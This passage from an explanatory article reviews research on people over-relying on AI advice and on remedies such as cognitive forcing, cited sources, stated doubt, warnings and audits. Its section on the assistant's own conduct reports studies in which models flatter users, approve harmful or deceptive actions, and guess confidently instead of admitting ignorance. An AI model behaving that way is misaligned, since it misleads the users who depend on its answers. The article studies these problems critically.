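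The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals, and for each one they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, people who saw its advice and explanation at once found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% under the forcing designs. People without the AI found it 49% of the time.

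Forcing therefore helped people resist wrong advice, but it didn't make them more accurate overall (57% with forcing, 56% without). The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss on its right answers could cancel a large gain on its wrong ones. By rough arithmetic from these averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing could still be worthwhile where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

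The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that a forced first judgement works better than a short delay. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who enjoy hard thinking gained the most from these designs but liked them less than getting the advice at once. The others got better at finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong, but not significantly better at the whole task. Forcing may therefore widen the gap between people who think carefully anyway and people who don't.

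Later results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained deliberate errors. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and others did both.

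Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But the reduction was significant only when compared with the what-if questions, not with no questions at all. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, even linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants rated the combination of both kinds as the most helpful, though it didn't significantly reduce over-reliance either.

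Asking people to make their own judgement first also only helps if they can make one. The radiologist can read the scan before seeing the software's result, but the man with the tablets asked the chatbot because he didn't know the answer, so a guess would give him little to compare its answer with.

### Sources, contradictions and stated doubt

Links to reliable sources could help people judge an AI's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A chatbot called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither.

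| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why the wrong answers seemed more convincing in the first row. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta gave a right answer without sources, 71% of people wanted to ask one if it gave no explanation, compared with 28% if it gave one.

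Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 percentage points and with wrong answers by 8.7. On these figures, the explanation would improve people's average accuracy only if the chatbot were right more than about 57% of the time. Many chatbots easily exceed that on ordinary questions, so a company that cares about average accuracy has a reason to provide both sources and explanations, even though people would reject more wrong answers with sources alone.

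Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants got 37% of the answers right if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't. They chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The experiment also favored sources, because all the links were real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that bad links might make an answer look better supported than it is.

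Contradictions in an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. One of Theta's wrong answers included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations that make the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions. Users can look for contradictions in an explanation, or ask the same question twice and compare the answers.

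A chatbot can also express doubt directly. In an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and others gave 404 people medical questions, along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves, though they still accepted some of the wrong ones. Less personal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

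Stated doubt can help people choose well only if it appears more often on wrong answers. Confidence scores must likewise track accuracy, so a system that reports 80% confidence on each of 100 scans should be right on about 80 of them. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their review-reading AI's scores before the experiment because the raw scores matched its accuracy poorly. Even good scores don't protect users from mistakes a system makes with high confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable scores are harder to compute for language models than for older systems that choose between a few labels.

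### General warnings

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. The same warning appears under every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three remedies, including a disclaimer and highlighting of the uncertain parts of an answer. Its 400 participants answered law-test questions or estimated numbers from pictures, then saw a language model's advice and could revise their answers. The remedies reduced over-reliance, but people also rejected more of the good advice, so appropriate reliance generally did not improve.

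A warning about specific cases, such as blurred scans, could work better than a general one, but only if the company has measured the software's error rate on those cases and is willing to publish it.

### How the remedies compare

Raees and Papangelis summarise what their 22 studies found about the influences on appropriate reliance.

| Effect on appropriate reliance | What the studies examined |
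|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing; deductive explanations; a second opinion; greater mental effort |
| Negative | Difficult tasks; a poor first impression of the system; people's assessment of their own ability; domain knowledge |
| None | Explanations by example; explanations that list important features; showing the AI's uncertainty |

The table suggests that getting people to think works better than describing the system to them, but each entry rests on only one to three studies, and the entry for cognitive forcing on just one. The negative row mostly lists circumstances, not remedies that anyone would try. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were laypeople, often doing tasks unrelated to their jobs, and seven studies used a simulated AI. A hospital can't conclude from "none" in the table that a confidence score would be useless to its radiologists, especially since participants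 in Bansal's experiments did well with one.

### The assistant's own conduct

These remedies all require effort from the user, but developers can also train a chatbot to sound only as sure as it should, admit ignorance and avoid flattery. Ordinary training can have the opposite effect because companies adjust their models using people's ratings of answers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which raters often preferred confident-sounding answers whether or not they were correct. Training on such ratings can also make a model more *sycophantic* (agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy).

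OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The first version, published in 2024, ranked a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below no answer. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would "endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. For example, someone who wants working code may not care to learn programming, but a student might later regret having Claude write her essays.

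These statements describe the companies' aims, and only tests can show whether their models meet them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its own models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking that counted only right answers would put the older model first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI argues that such rankings are one reason developers keep producing models that guess.

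Independent researchers tested 11 models for flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025). When users described something they had done, the models approved about 50% more often than other people did, including in cases that involved deception or other harm. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

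These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current ones follow the companies' rules. But they explain why a company may be tempted to relax those rules. Customers reward flattery and may not recognize it. Someone who has just quarrelled with her sister, for example, may not notice that the chatbot would have taken the sister's side if the sister had asked.

### Checks beyond the user

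Users also need someone to measure a system's error rate on cases like theirs, as the Michigan researchers did for Epic's sepsis model, and to publish the result where hospitals will find it before they buy.

Records of harm can reveal problems that tests miss. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They used three language models to classify each incident and counted it as over-reliance only if all three agreed. The number of such incidents grew between 2015 and 2025 as people used AI more, while their share of the total stayed steady. The database can't show how common over-reliance is, because it covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and nobody knows how many times people used these systems without harm.

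Compulsory reporting can fill some of the gaps. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device must generally tell the regulator within 30 days of learning that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Reporting works best when the failure is visible, like a broken pump. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour that her software also missed, the hospital may record the mistake as hers, and the manufacturer may never hear of it. Hospitals would have to store the software's output with each scan for anyone to trace the connection later.

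Audits have a similar weakness if companies decide for themselves whether they need one. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for these summaries from 391 employers and found 18. The others hadn't necessarily broken the law, because employers have much discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. The required audit also compares only how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. It doesn't measure how well the people selected later do the job, so an employer can't use a favourable audit to judge how often to follow the tool's advice.
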